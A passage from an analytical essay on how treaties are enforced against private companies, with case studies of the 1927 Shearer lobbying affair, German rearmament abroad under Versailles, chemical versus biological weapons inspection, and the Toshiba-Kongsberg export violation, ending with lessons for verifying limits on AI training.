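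Shearer's fee was very small compared with the profits at stake. By the companies' own later figures, they made about $10.7 million in profit on four of the cruisers from 1927. If a treaty would have cost them all of that, the fee was worth paying as long as he raised the chance that the talks would fail by a quarter of a percentage point. If a treaty would have cost them a tenth of it, he had to raise the chance by 2.3 points. The payment is therefore evidence of what the companies wanted, but very weak evidence of whether they expected him to succeed.

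Shearer obtained press credentials and gave reporters tables of gun sizes and tonnages, which he took from a booklet by the Navy's General Board. He claimed that Britain already had more battleship tonnage than the Washington treaty allowed. The New York Times repeated the charge, and Britain protested to the State Department.

The public learned who was paying Shearer only because he sued the three companies for more money in 1929. Time's *Lobbyist Shearer* reported his claim that they had paid him $51,230 and still owed him $257,655. President Herbert Hoover, who was then trying to negotiate a new naval agreement, accepted in his *Statement on Disclosures of Propagandizing Against Naval Reduction* (1929) that any American could campaign openly for a larger navy, but objected to companies with naval contracts doing so in secret. Bethlehem's president replied that he had not heard of Shearer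 until December 1927. He wrote that his company had paid a third of the fee for an "observer" and had dismissed Shearer after learning that he was a propagandist.

A Senate subcommittee took evidence from September 1929 to January 1930. The president of New York Shipbuilding put the total payments at about $46,750, according to the Australian Press Association's *Big Navies*. He too maintained that Shearer had gone to Geneva only to observe. Senator William Borah, who had proposed the inquiry, wondered whether the shipbuilders were "living in an intellectual cave". Shearer had boasted of his success for two years, but the Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist* reports that he testified that he did not claim to have broken up the conference, and that no American delegate had wanted it to fail.

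The Senate Munitions Committee, usually called the Nye Committee after its chairman, Gerald Nye, re-examined the affair in the mid-1930s. It noted that the companies had kept Shearer's employment secret and that their testimony to the two inquiries did not entirely match. The companies also kept paying him while he promoted a war scare with Britain in 1928 and 1929, which is hard to reconcile with hiring him only to observe one conference.

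Shearer testified that an admiral had urged him to go to Geneva, and the Navy did not deny that he had its confidential documents there. The Nye Committee (1936) found no record of any munitions company ever helping a proposal to limit arms. Four of its members wanted to nationalise the industry and three wanted stricter supervision, according to the Press Association's *Munition Makers*.

### Did Shearer wreck the conference?

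The best contemporary evidence for Shearer's influence comes from Wythe Williams of the New York Times, who wrote that if Shearer's job was to help wreck the conference, opinion at Geneva would be that "he earned his money" (reprinted in Time's *Epic Lobby*). But Williams was on good terms with Shearer and had printed his accusations against Britain, so he had some reason to think the stories mattered. Fanning concludes that Shearer made little difference. Shearer learned few secrets at Geneva and missed the biggest leak of the conference, when French journalists revealed how much cruiser tonnage Britain wanted.

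That tonnage was a much larger obstacle than any lobbyist. Britain wanted seventy cruisers, fifteen of them heavy and the rest light ships with six-inch guns. Admiral Jellicoe explained that twenty-five would accompany the battle fleet, leaving forty-five to protect trade. Twelve of those would be refitting or refuelling at any time, and the other thirty-three would have to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or about one for every 2,500 miles.

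The United States wanted the right to match Britain, at a lower total and with more heavy cruisers carrying eight-inch guns. American naval officers believed that even equal fleets would leave Britain stronger because, as *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* explains, Britain had bases around the world and five times as many large merchant ships that it could convert into cruisers. Both navies had serious strategic arguments and would have made them whether or not Shearer had gone to Geneva.

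In mid-July the British and Japanese delegates worked out a compromise that allowed Britain and the United States twelve heavy cruisers each and Japan eight. The American delegation's draft cable to Washington included some arguments for making concessions. Admiral Frank Schofield, one of its naval advisers, rewrote the cable without them. Coolidge then refused to deviate from the original American plan.

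The British government was no more flexible. The Cabinet called its delegates home, and Winston Churchill and the Admiralty persuaded it to insist on six-inch guns for light cruisers. Most ministers thought a breakdown of the talks would be less bad than accepting the American demands, according to Szudarek (2014), in *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)*. Lord Robert Cecil, one of the two chief British delegates, resigned from the government in protest.

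The same three powers agreed on cruiser limits in London in 1930, even though the shipyards still wanted orders. By then Hoover and the new British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, were determined to get a treaty and had taken control of the negotiations from their admirals. This is strong evidence that the shipbuilders could not block an agreement that both governments wanted. It isn't conclusive, because the scandal had just made it much harder for the shipbuilders to try to block one.

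Shearer may have had more influence in Washington. After the conference failed, the Navy asked Congress for seventy-one new ships. Peace groups campaigned against the bill, and in February 1929 Congress approved fifteen cruisers and an aircraft carrier. Time reported that Shearer handed out anti-British pamphlets at the Capitol during the debate. But Fanning finds that many members of Congress backed the bill because they resented the failure at Geneva and a later naval deal between Britain and France.

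Three of the four conditions would probably have held for a cruiser treaty, so it should have been easy to enforce against the shipbuilders. A 10,000-ton warship takes years to build and is hard to hide. An American yard had little reason to build one that the Navy had not ordered, and it could not easily move its slipways abroad.

The fourth condition, that enforcement be worth the political trouble it causes, was the weak one. Fanning judges that Coolidge wanted disarmament only if he could get it easily. A president who values a treaty so little may give it up without much pressure from companies.

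### What Versailles forbade

The victors of the First World War imposed the Treaty of Versailles on Germany in 1919. It limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines, poison gas and an air force. The treaty also restricted companies directly. Only factories with Allied approval could make arms, and Germany could neither import nor export them. German shipyards could not build submarines even for commercial use. The Allies at first banned Germany from making any aircraft, then limited the performance of civilian ones until 1926.

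Most of these rules applied to activity in Germany. The treaty did require the government to stop Germans from leaving to join or train foreign armed forces, but it had no comparable rule for engineers who designed weapons at foreign companies. German firms could therefore preserve their expertise by moving the work abroad, sometimes without breaking the letter of the treaty.

### How the work moved abroad

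In July 1922 three German shipyards, one of them owned by Krupp, founded a Dutch company, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS). The German navy helped fund it, and it eventually had its headquarters in The Hague. IvS designed submarines for foreign navies, which gave its designers paid work and gave the company a plausible reason to exist.

Some of these submarines were also prototypes for Germany. The German navy based its Type I on a submarine built in Cádiz, Spain, in 1929–30 and later bought by Turkey. A Finnish yard launched the *Vesikko*, the model for the smaller Type II, in May 1933. Britain agreed in June 1935 that Germany could have submarines again, and the German navy commissioned its first new one eleven days later. It could do so that quickly only because the design and much of the construction were already finished.

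During the 1920s Krupp, Germany's best-known gunmaker, acquired about a third of the shares in the Swedish arms company Bofors in exchange for patents and manufacturing rights, and Krupp engineers continued to develop guns there. The German military certainly knew, since the defence ministry and Krupp secretly agreed in early 1922 to work together to get around the treaty. But Krupp also had a commercial motive, because it owned valuable patents that it could no longer use at home. Of the three ventures, this one looks most like a company acting in its own interest with the military's approval.

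The military was most involved with Junkers, an aircraft manufacturer. The army wanted a source of warplanes that Allied inspectors could not reach, and the Soviet government wanted German technology. Junkers agreed in 1922 to run a plant at Fili, near Moscow, after the army promised it money. The plant built far fewer aircraft than planned and lost a lot of money, and the company and the army quarrelled over who should cover the losses.

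As with Shearer, a quarrel over money exposed the secret military work in Russia after official oversight had failed to. In 1926 Junkers set out its complaints in a memorandum that reached members of the German parliament. That December the Manchester Guardian published an account of the work, a former chancellor denounced it in parliament, and the government fell within days.

### What the inspectors could see

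The Inter-Allied Military Control Commission inspected Germany's land armaments from 1920 until January 1927, while separate Allied commissions covered ships and aircraft. Its inspectors supervised the destruction of millions of rifles and tens of thousands of guns, and visited factories all over the country. They also met constant obstruction, and their work largely stopped in 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr. They found many breaches during a general inspection in 1924.

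But the inspectors had no right to enter an office in The Hague, a gun factory in Sweden or an aircraft plant near Moscow. Strict inspection at home made moving abroad more attractive, as a higher penalty can in the model.

Other companies sometimes knew more than the inspectors did. German companies began making and exporting military powder in 1924, violating the treaty. The Nye Committee found that Nobel in Britain and du Pont in the United States knew about this, but nobody told the State Department. Du Pont's officials explained that the violation was allowed because British and German chemical companies had close commercial relations. Competitors can monitor a treaty well because they understand the industry and notice unexpected products on the market. But they need to gain more from reporting a breach than from keeping quiet, and these companies evidently did not.

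### Whose breach was it?

To an outsider, IvS would have looked like a Dutch company selling submarine designs to foreign navies, and it would have looked much the same if the shipyards had acted without the German navy. Krupp's investment in Bofors and Junkers's contract in Moscow also made sense as business decisions. A cheating state could therefore blame its companies, as in the model's Bayes example. To prove the state's involvement, even someone who suspected it would have needed evidence of who was paying and giving orders, which only the participants had.

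The German state was also divided. Without parliament's knowledge, a navy captain, Walter Lohmann, ran a secret fund for rearmament projects, including IvS. In 1927 a Berlin newspaper exposed the fund after Lohmann put some of its money into a failing film company. He lost his post, and the defence minister resigned.

The official investigation of the Lohmann affair concentrated on the financial losses. In October 1928 the cabinet learned about the navy's secret projects and let them continue under its own supervision. A foreign government could have mistaken the affair for an honest state punishing an official who had broken the rules. This suggests that a rival who sees a government punish a breach should also check what the punishment was for and whether the forbidden work stopped.

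Germany punished people who exposed its rearmament. In 1931 a court sentenced Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the magazine *Die Weltbühne*, to eighteen months in prison for publishing an article about secret military aviation.

Of the four conditions, only the first was even partly met, since the armed forces could see most of the breaches because they were helping to organise them. The other three failed badly:

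- **Penalties above gains.** The expected penalty for a company was close to zero, and some companies received public money for the forbidden work.
- **No profit in leaving.** Foreign customers and military subsidies made moving abroad attractive, although Junkers found that the subsidies could stop.
- **Enforcement worth its political cost.** Most German politicians regarded the treaty as an injustice, so enforcing it vigorously would have brought them political damage and little they valued in return.

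Better information would not have fixed this on the German side, where army officers were paying for the work, and it might not have changed much on the Allied side either. Allied intelligence services knew about parts of the work abroad, and the inspectors had reported serious breaches in Germany. But Britain in particular wanted better relations with Germany, and the Allies withdrew the commission in 1927. The companies' commercial explanations suited both the German officers and the foreign governments that did not want a confrontation.

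## Chemical and biological weapons treaties: why one industry accepted inspection and another resisted

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors based in The Hague enter private chemical plants around the world. American chemical companies helped write the inspection rules. When governments tried to add similar inspections to the ban on biological weapons, American drug companies objected to much of the plan, and the United States rejected it in July 2001.

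### How the chemical treaty reaches a private plant

The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It could not simply ban their ingredients, because many of them also go into medicines, pesticides and plastics. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, explains in *Controlled Chemicals* that the treaty instead lists chemicals in three schedules, with the strictest rules for the most dangerous:

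- Schedule 1 covers weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, and ingredients with little or no commercial use. No state may make more than one tonne of them a year.
- Schedule 2 covers ingredients with limited commercial uses. One is thiodiglycol, which can become either ink or mustard gas.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk. One is phosgene, a weapon of the First World War that manufacturers now need for plastics.

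Companies declare what they make to their own government, which sends the declarations to the OPCW. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals. For most of them, a plant has to declare its activity if it handles more than one tonne a year, and it becomes open to routine inspection above ten tonnes. For the most toxic chemicals on the list, the thresholds are one kilogram for declaration and ten kilograms for inspection.

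The OPCW must give the government at least 48 hours' notice of a routine inspection at one of these plants. The inspectors normally stay no more than 96 hours and come at most twice a year. They check that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals, that its output matches its declaration, and that nothing has gone missing. They can follow the pipes, take samples and read the relevant records, but the annex mentions only the "external aspect" of the reaction vessels. A written agreement for each plant usually settles the details in advance.

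Any member state can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member state, declared or not, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member executive council vote to stop it. The inspected state can still protect secrets through "managed access", negotiating what the inspectors see. Staff can, for example, lock up documents or cover a machine, as long as the state makes every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. No government requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

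International law does not normally hold a state responsible for what private companies do, so the treaty also had to bind those companies through national law. Article VII obliges every member to pass penal legislation that applies to "natural or legal persons", meaning people and companies, according to the OPCW's guidance. Each member must also apply that law to its own citizens abroad, but this requirement covers only natural persons. On paper, it would have applied to the German submarine designers in The Hague but not to their employer.

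Many governments have been slow to write the ban on chemical weapons into national law. The OPCW (2024) counted 153 member states, or 79 per cent, that had fully done so, and 149 that had fully provided for penalties. In the remaining states, a company might do what the treaty forbids without clearly committing a crime.

### How chemical companies came to support inspection

In 1978 the American delegation to the chemical weapons talks invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main trade body of the US chemical industry, to advise it. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, describes this as a farsighted decision that built trust over several years. The association's president, Frederick Webber, told senators in April 1997 that protecting confidential business information had been its top priority. Its members had helped draft the rules for inspections and record-keeping,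 then tried them out in what he called "live fire tests" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997).

The resulting rules placed a fairly light burden on most companies. Oil refineries, plastics makers and breweries were exempt. The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 American plant sites to submit declarations, but more than 90 per cent would have to fill in only a three-page form giving their location and rough level of production. It expected inspectors to make routine visits to about 40 commercial sites a year.

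Opponents replied that the CMA did not speak for everyone affected. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee, said the CMA represented 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had argued that big companies cope well with regulation, which helps keep smaller competitors out. That would give large manufacturers a self-interested reason to support the treaty, but it can't fully explain the industry's support. According to *Business backs the CWC*, by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the trade association for makers of specialised chemicals also wanted the Senate to ratify, and its 260 members were typically small businesses.

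The objections about secrecy were harder to dismiss. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Houston company, worried that a visitor could learn its process just by seeing the equipment layout and the temperatures. A Commerce official answered that an agreement for the plant could keep inspectors away from anything the company wanted to hide. But this kind of managed access does little to protect information that inspectors can get from outside a building. Kathleen Bailey of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a mock inspection at a rocket propellant factory, where samples taken outside the building had revealed classified details of the ingredients and how the factory combined them.

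The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it came into force (Congressional Research Service, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). Approval required two-thirds of the votes, so the treaty would have failed if eight supporters had voted against it. Tucker considers the CMA's endorsement crucial, which is plausible given the small margin.

### The cost of staying outside

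The chemical companies also had a financial reason to want ratification. From the end of April 2000, three years after the treaty came into force, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The United States had insisted on trade sanctions during the negotiations to pressure states that refused to join. If the Senate rejected the treaty, America's trading partners would have to apply those sanctions to American companies.

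The CMA estimated that this would put $500–600 million of two-way trade at risk each year, according to *Industry, business support CWC* by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention. That was only about 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in exports, but it was still a lot compared with the burden of inspection. If we assume for illustration that a tenth of the trade at risk was profit, the industry stood to lose at least $50 million a year, or more than $1 million for each of the roughly 40 sites inspectors would visit.

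The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the CMA supported the treaty because it hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber, testifying to the senators, called the suggestion shameful. The suspicion seems weak. The Commerce Department testified that the treaty would not require it to relax its controls on exports to Iran even if Iran joined, and the wish to keep existing customers in Europe and Japan was enough to explain the CMA's support.

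This ban would have punished every American exporter of these chemicals if the United States had stayed out of the treaty, whereas a fine punishes only the company that breaks a rule. The ban therefore gave companies a reason to lobby for the treaty. In the model, it reduced L, the political cost of the rules.

### The exemptions Congress added

The Senate approved the treaty on the condition that inspectors could not take samples out of the United States for analysis, even though they might need an outside laboratory to settle a doubtful case. The bill to put the treaty into effect at home also let the president refuse a challenge inspection that might threaten national security. Amy Smithson's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998) argued that this power directly contradicted the promise to accept such inspections anywhere, and that other countries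 would copy it. Congress enacted the law in October 1998 with the power still in it.

Smithson notes that the objections behind these exemptions came from members of Congress, and that the chemical industry, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had all accepted the inspection rules. A government can therefore have its companies' support for a treaty and still fail to deliver everything it promised.

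The delay in passing the law also left chemical companies without legal instructions for reporting their production, which they were willing to do. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, the United States was in violation of the treaty by 1999 because it had not submitted its declaration. Other countries did not want inspectors to return to their plants before American plants had been inspected, so industry inspections slowed to what the OPCW's director-general called "a token rate". The missed declaration was an involuntary defection in Putnam's sense, although the companies had not caused it.

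Inspections later became routine. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, and India (2025) urged it to return to that number. Member states approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in the OPCW's *Programme and Budget* (2025).

### The biological protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. It bans biological weapons but lets its members keep dangerous microbes for vaccines, medicine and other peaceful purposes. After large secret weapons programmes were discovered in the Soviet Union and Iraq, members began negotiating a protocol, or supplementary treaty, in January 1995. Under the drafts, which borrowed heavily from the chemical treaty, states would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept investigations of suspected violations, and allow some visits to declared sites even when nobody had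 accused them of a violation.

Biological production is much harder to inspect. Tucker points out that a militarily useful amount of anthrax might be only a few kilograms, which a 50-litre fermentor could produce in weeks. The same equipment makes vaccines, antibiotics and yogurt. Even a large quantity of poison may have a legitimate purpose, since a factory that makes botulinum vaccine first produces the toxin and inactivates it only near the end. An inspector has to judge what the product is for, whereas at a chemical plant identifying and weighing a listed substance is often enough.

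The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug companies' trade association, supported the protocol's aims. But its main worries, according to *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests*, were the loss of trade secrets, unjustified damage to companies' reputations, and expensive new regulation. Drug companies had more to lose than makers of bulk chemicals because a stolen microbe can reproduce. Tucker's example is the genetically engineered organism that produces human insulin, whose DNA sequences alone had been valued at more than $1 billion.

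PhRMA's 1996 position, which Tucker summarises, would have limited inspections to cases where a state had made a specific accusation. An inspection would have needed the votes of three-quarters of an executive council, whereas under the chemical treaty it goes ahead unless three-quarters vote against it. In a council of 41 members, any 11 could have blocked a biological inspection by withholding their votes, while blocking a chemical one takes 31. PhRMA also wanted the inspected company to have the final say on what was a trade secret.

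Drug and biotechnology companies also argued that routine visits would be useless. A plant that had been making weapons could flush its equipment with bleach before the inspectors arrived, industry officials told Lisa Seachrist of BioWorld, a biotechnology news service. This is a serious objection to visits announced long in advance, but a weaker one to checking records. UN inspectors in Iraq, for example, built much of their case on 17 tons of imported bacterial food that Iraq could not account for.

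The industry accepted some forms of inspection. PhRMA and the main biotechnology association had both supported ratification of the chemical treaty, which exempted plants that made their chemicals by biological processes. In August 2000 PhRMA representatives wrote a joint paper with members of the Federation of American Scientists, which favoured stronger inspections. In *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), the two groups agreed on annual declarations and on investigations of suspected violations, provided that site managers rather than officials controlled access to private plants. They still disagreed about visits to plants where no violation was alleged.

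More consultation might have narrowed the gap further. Tucker blames the White House for largely excluding PhRMA from the process, in contrast to how the CMA was treated. Some industry scientists later argued that inspectors could monitor drug plants without exposing their secrets. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (2004) brought together more than a dozen of these scientists and their managers to design trial inspections, but by then the negotiations had been over for three years.

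### Trade secrets or biodefence?

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, told the other delegations in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that no changes would fix it. The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argues that thousands or even tens of thousands of American sites were relevant to the treaty, and that they changed too often for anyone to keep an accurate list. It adds that visits might reveal trade secrets, or that a competitor might use them to spread a false accusation that would damage a company before it could clear its name. It also argues that the protocol would endanger American biodefence, the research that protects soldiers and civilians against biological attack.

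Several of these points closely resembled PhRMA's. In the *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), held the same day, Mahley denied that drug companies' lobbying had determined the decision. A denial from the official who announced the policy is weak evidence by itself, but the record supports it. The government had already gone against PhRMA's wishes twice, first by proposing compulsory visits in January 1998 to clear up doubts about a declaration, and later by accepting random visits. The final rejection also went much further than PhRMA's published objections, since the association accepted declarations and investigations in principle.

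Six weeks later, the New York Times published a rival explanation. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without a fuse. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy, and it was planning to make a more potent strain of anthrax to test its vaccine. Officials told the reporters that the need to keep such work secret was "a significant reason" for rejecting the protocol. Inspectors would probably have been able to visit the Ohio laboratory of Battelle, the private contractor chosen to make the anthrax.

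When reporters asked whether the secrecy of these projects was connected with the rejection, Victoria Clarke, a Pentagon spokeswoman, answered "Absolutely not" (Brugger 2001, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*). But she added that the protocol's main problem was that it would make biodefence very hard. Mahley had said in July that the United States had more national security interests at risk than any other participant. So even if the three projects played no part, the government admitted that it was protecting work of this kind.

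Biodefence therefore seems a better explanation than drug company lobbying, though the two reinforced each other. The Defense, Energy and Commerce departments had favoured weak inspections for years, and PhRMA was their ally. The government could also talk about a drug company's trade secrets more easily than about a germ factory in Nevada. The case fits Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between proving compliance and exposing a state's defences, except that some of the defences were in a private laboratory.

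Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have failed even without American opposition. Russia, which the United States suspected of continuing the Soviet programme, wanted definitions and quantity limits that could have protected illegal work. Iran, China and others demanded an end to Western export controls on biological equipment. Any text needed consensus, and in May 2001 a group including China, Iran and Pakistan had already called for a return to the previous draft. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation until that February, so he had some interest in spreading the blame, but he cites the other countries' own proposals. His account makes it doubtful that Washington destroyed a treaty that was about to succeed, but it does not explain why Washington wanted to end the talks.

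### The two treaties by the four conditions

| | Chemical treaty | Biological protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors check | Listed chemicals, often by the tonne | Whether ordinary biological work has a hostile purpose |
| American sites | About 2,000 declared, some 200 open to routine inspection | Thousands or tens of thousands potentially relevant |
| What a company could lose | Details of its processes | Microbes worth $1 billion or more, and its reputation |
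| What a company gained | Continued access to $500–600 million of trade a year | No comparable reward |

The largest difference is in the first condition, that a government can see a breach. Mahley explained that inspection suits chemistry because production is economical only in a limited number of plants, and because the corrosive, poisonous ingredients require recognisable equipment. An undeclared plant of this kind is therefore suspicious in itself, whereas an undeclared fermentor proves almost nothing.

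Penalties matter less in both cases than they did for Krupp or the American shipyards, because a drug or chemical company has almost no commercial reason to make a banned weapon. In the model's terms, g is close to zero, and even a modest risk of prison for managers should outweigh it. The greater fear was that a government or a terrorist group would use a civilian plant as cover.

A company has little to gain by leaving the country under the chemical treaty either. The treaty has 193 members, and the only United Nations members outside it are Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. A company that moved to one of them would lose its trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with the treaty's members. This condition was never tested for the biological protocol, which did not take effect, but a drug company with no wish to make weapons would probably not have given up the American market to avoid an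 inspection.

The two treaties differed on the fourth condition, that enforcement be worth the political difficulty, almost as clearly as on the first. The chemical industry's support made ratification politically easier, and the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons, so inspectors were likely to expose few military secrets it wanted to keep. The government doubted that biological inspections would catch violators and expected them to expose its own research.

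### What carries over to AI training

The chemical treaty is an unusual precedent. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), it is one of only two major non-nuclear agreements since the Second World War that required verification. The paper focuses on rules for AI training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips, because compliance with them looks relatively easy to check. Mahley's two reasons why chemical plants are easy to find also apply to training on that scale, since only a limited number of data centres can do it and they are recognisable. A limit on computing power would also resemble a limit on tonnes of chemicals, because an inspector could measure it without deciding what the model was for.

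This resemblance could weaken over time. *The Tragedy of Productivity* predicts that ordinary equipment will eventually do the work of today's largest data centres. If so, inspectors would face a problem closer to that of biological weapons, with many small sites that all have innocent uses.

AI companies already look more like drug companies than chemical companies in the secrets they have to protect. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can be worth billions and are as easy to copy as a microbe. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), which draws lessons for AI from earlier arms agreements, suggests that verification may require on-site inspections and access to code and data centres. Reading the code would reveal far more than looking at the outside of a chemical reactor. A treaty that checked only the number of chips and how they were used would probably meet less resistance.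 The paper also mentions hardware that could automatically alert an international authority to unauthorised code.

The same paper describes the OPCW's power to carry out challenge inspections as crucial to the chemical treaty's effectiveness. Nobody used that power for at least 25 years, so it can only have worked by deterring violations, and deterrence is hard to demonstrate. The treaty's routine inspections are a better-tested model for AI, and AI companies could help design and rehearse similar inspections, as the CMA did for the chemical industry.

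The trade ban would be harder to copy in an AI treaty. American chemical companies feared it because their foreign customers and suppliers were going to join the treaty with or without the United States. If the United States stayed out of an AI treaty, the members would have less to withhold from American developers, which already have the leading models and access to the best chips. The members could still close their markets to these companies, but only if they were willing to give up the companies' models.

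The most important difference between the chemical weapons ban and a limit on AI training is what they forbid. Webber could truthfully tell the Senate that his industry did not produce chemical weapons, so the ban required some paperwork and a few inspections but let his members keep making all their products. A limit on training would stop AI companies from building the models their investors are paying for. Good inspection rules can protect a company's secrets, but the company would still object to losing its next model.

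No existing inspectorate can fill this gap. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) observes that Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised for weapons specialists to do work much like that of treaty inspectors, except that they answer to the company. The OPCW has the expertise but cannot make an AI company submit its tests for review. An equivalent of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention would require each government to compel its own companies to do so. The American experience suggests passing the necessary law before the treaty takes effect. US chemical companies were willing to report in 1997 but were still waiting for instructions when the United States fell into breach.

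## Cold War export controls and the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies also agreed on a list of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. Each government had to enforce the list on its own companies through export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to send listed goods abroad. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment that could cut quieter submarine propellers.

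### How CoCom worked

The allies drew up their list in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which they founded in 1949 and held in secret in Paris. By the mid-1980s its fifteen members were Japan and most of NATO. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) describes it as a "gentlemen's agreement" without a treaty. Every member had to consent before CoCom restricted a product or let someone sell a restricted one. Each government then issued licences and punished offenders under its own law. CoCom had about a dozen staff and no power to penalise a member that did either badly.

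At first the allies depended on American aid, which Congress threatened to withhold from countries that exported strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. By the 1980s Europe and Japan had advanced manufacturers of their own. According to *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023), they suspected Washington of wording the list to block their exports but not those of American competitors. American companies had complaints too. In 1976 Cyril Bath, an American toolmaker, wanted to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union, and Washington took the request to CoCom because a French company was already selling similar ones. The French had never asked CoCom's permission and did not admit to the sales, so CoCom rejected the request.

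Enforcement was very uneven. Wrubel counts 620 American export control officials, against six in Norway and thirty in Japan. Japan handled 200,000 licences a year and had hired twenty of its thirty officials only after the scandal. The laws in Japan and Norway were also weak. A Tokyo court ruled in 1969 that the trade ministry could restrict exports only for economic reasons, which made its CoCom controls illegal. The ministry kept applying them and exporters rarely objected, according to a paper by Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm. In Norway it was not a crime to break CoCom's rules, only to lie about it on a licence application.

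### The sale

An American spy ring had told the Soviets how easily the US Navy could track their submarines by propeller noise. Around 1980 a Soviet trading organisation asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office, to find machines for cutting propellers. Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, which was 50.8 per cent owned by the electronics group Toshiba.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to sell four milling machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high and could move along nine axes at once, while CoCom's limit was two. The Soviet buyers wanted the controllers, the computers that guide the cutting, to come from Kongsberg, Norway's state-owned arms maker. Wicken (1988), in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* ("Quiet propeller in a political storm"), puts Kongsberg's contract at about $2 million, but King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case*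 (2014) gives $10.4 million. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, handled the export because Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam had already attracted official attention.

Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a simpler two-axis machine to improve Leningrad's electricity supply. It attached two-axis controls for the journey and arranged to have them converted in the Soviet Union. Kongsberg also told its government that its controllers could handle only two axes. The Tokyo District Court, in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988), found that MITI's officials normally trusted large trading companies and assumed that applications were truthful. Neither country's customs service was equipped to check the machinery. By 1984 the machines were at a Leningrad shipyard, and Toshiba Machine had sold the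 Soviet Union four five-axis machines for another $10.7 million.

Both sellers needed the business. Toshiba Machine had turned to communist countries when the oil crisis reduced demand elsewhere, and Kongsberg's computer division was close to collapse. Norwegian police later examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974 and concluded that the sale of 112 of them broke CoCom's rules. Wicken considers most of these breaches minor, because Norway would probably have licensed the equipment if Kongsberg had asked. He counts 17 controllers that gave the Soviet Union technology CoCom meant to deny it.

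### An insider's letter

In December 1985 Kazuo Kumagai, who had run Wako Koeki's Moscow office, described the sale in a letter to CoCom. Japanese officials claimed he had first asked for money to keep quiet. Pentagon officials said they had uncovered the sale from a series of other clues.

MITI looked into it and reported in March 1986 that it had "no clear grounds for suspecting illegal exports", according to a chronology by the Japanese company Timewell. The Tokyo District Court found that the participants had agreed to destroy documents and send MITI a false report. In December two senior Pentagon officials flew to Tokyo with details, but a full investigation began only after the American defence secretary contacted his Japanese counterpart. Police searched Toshiba Machine in April 1987. By then the three-year limit for prosecuting the machine sale had expired, though it probably had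 not when Kumagai wrote his letter.

Norway was sceptical too. After an American warning in January 1987, its trade ministry checked Kongsberg's licence applications, which were false, and found nothing wrong. The defence minister, Johan Jørgen Holst, later explained that the Americans had raised false alarms before. Norwegian police began investigating in March and confirmed the allegations within weeks.

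Outsiders also had reason to wonder whether Toshiba Machine had deceived the Japanese government or acted with its help. Wrubel cites Japanese press reports that a MITI memo had advised the company how to evade the rules. The court blamed the company for exploiting the officials' trust, which would make Japan's breach an involuntary defection. Some American politicians wanted to punish the governments as well as the companies.

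### The penalties in Japan and Norway

In March 1988 the Tokyo District Court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, or about $15,700. The nine-axis machines were worth about 4.125 billion yen, roughly two thousand times as much. Two executives received suspended prison sentences of ten months and a year. Because of the time limit, prosecutors had brought charges only over spare parts and software worth about 24 million yen. Japanese law allowed fines of up to three times the value of an illegal shipment, so a prompt prosecution could have led to a fine of more than 12 billion yen.

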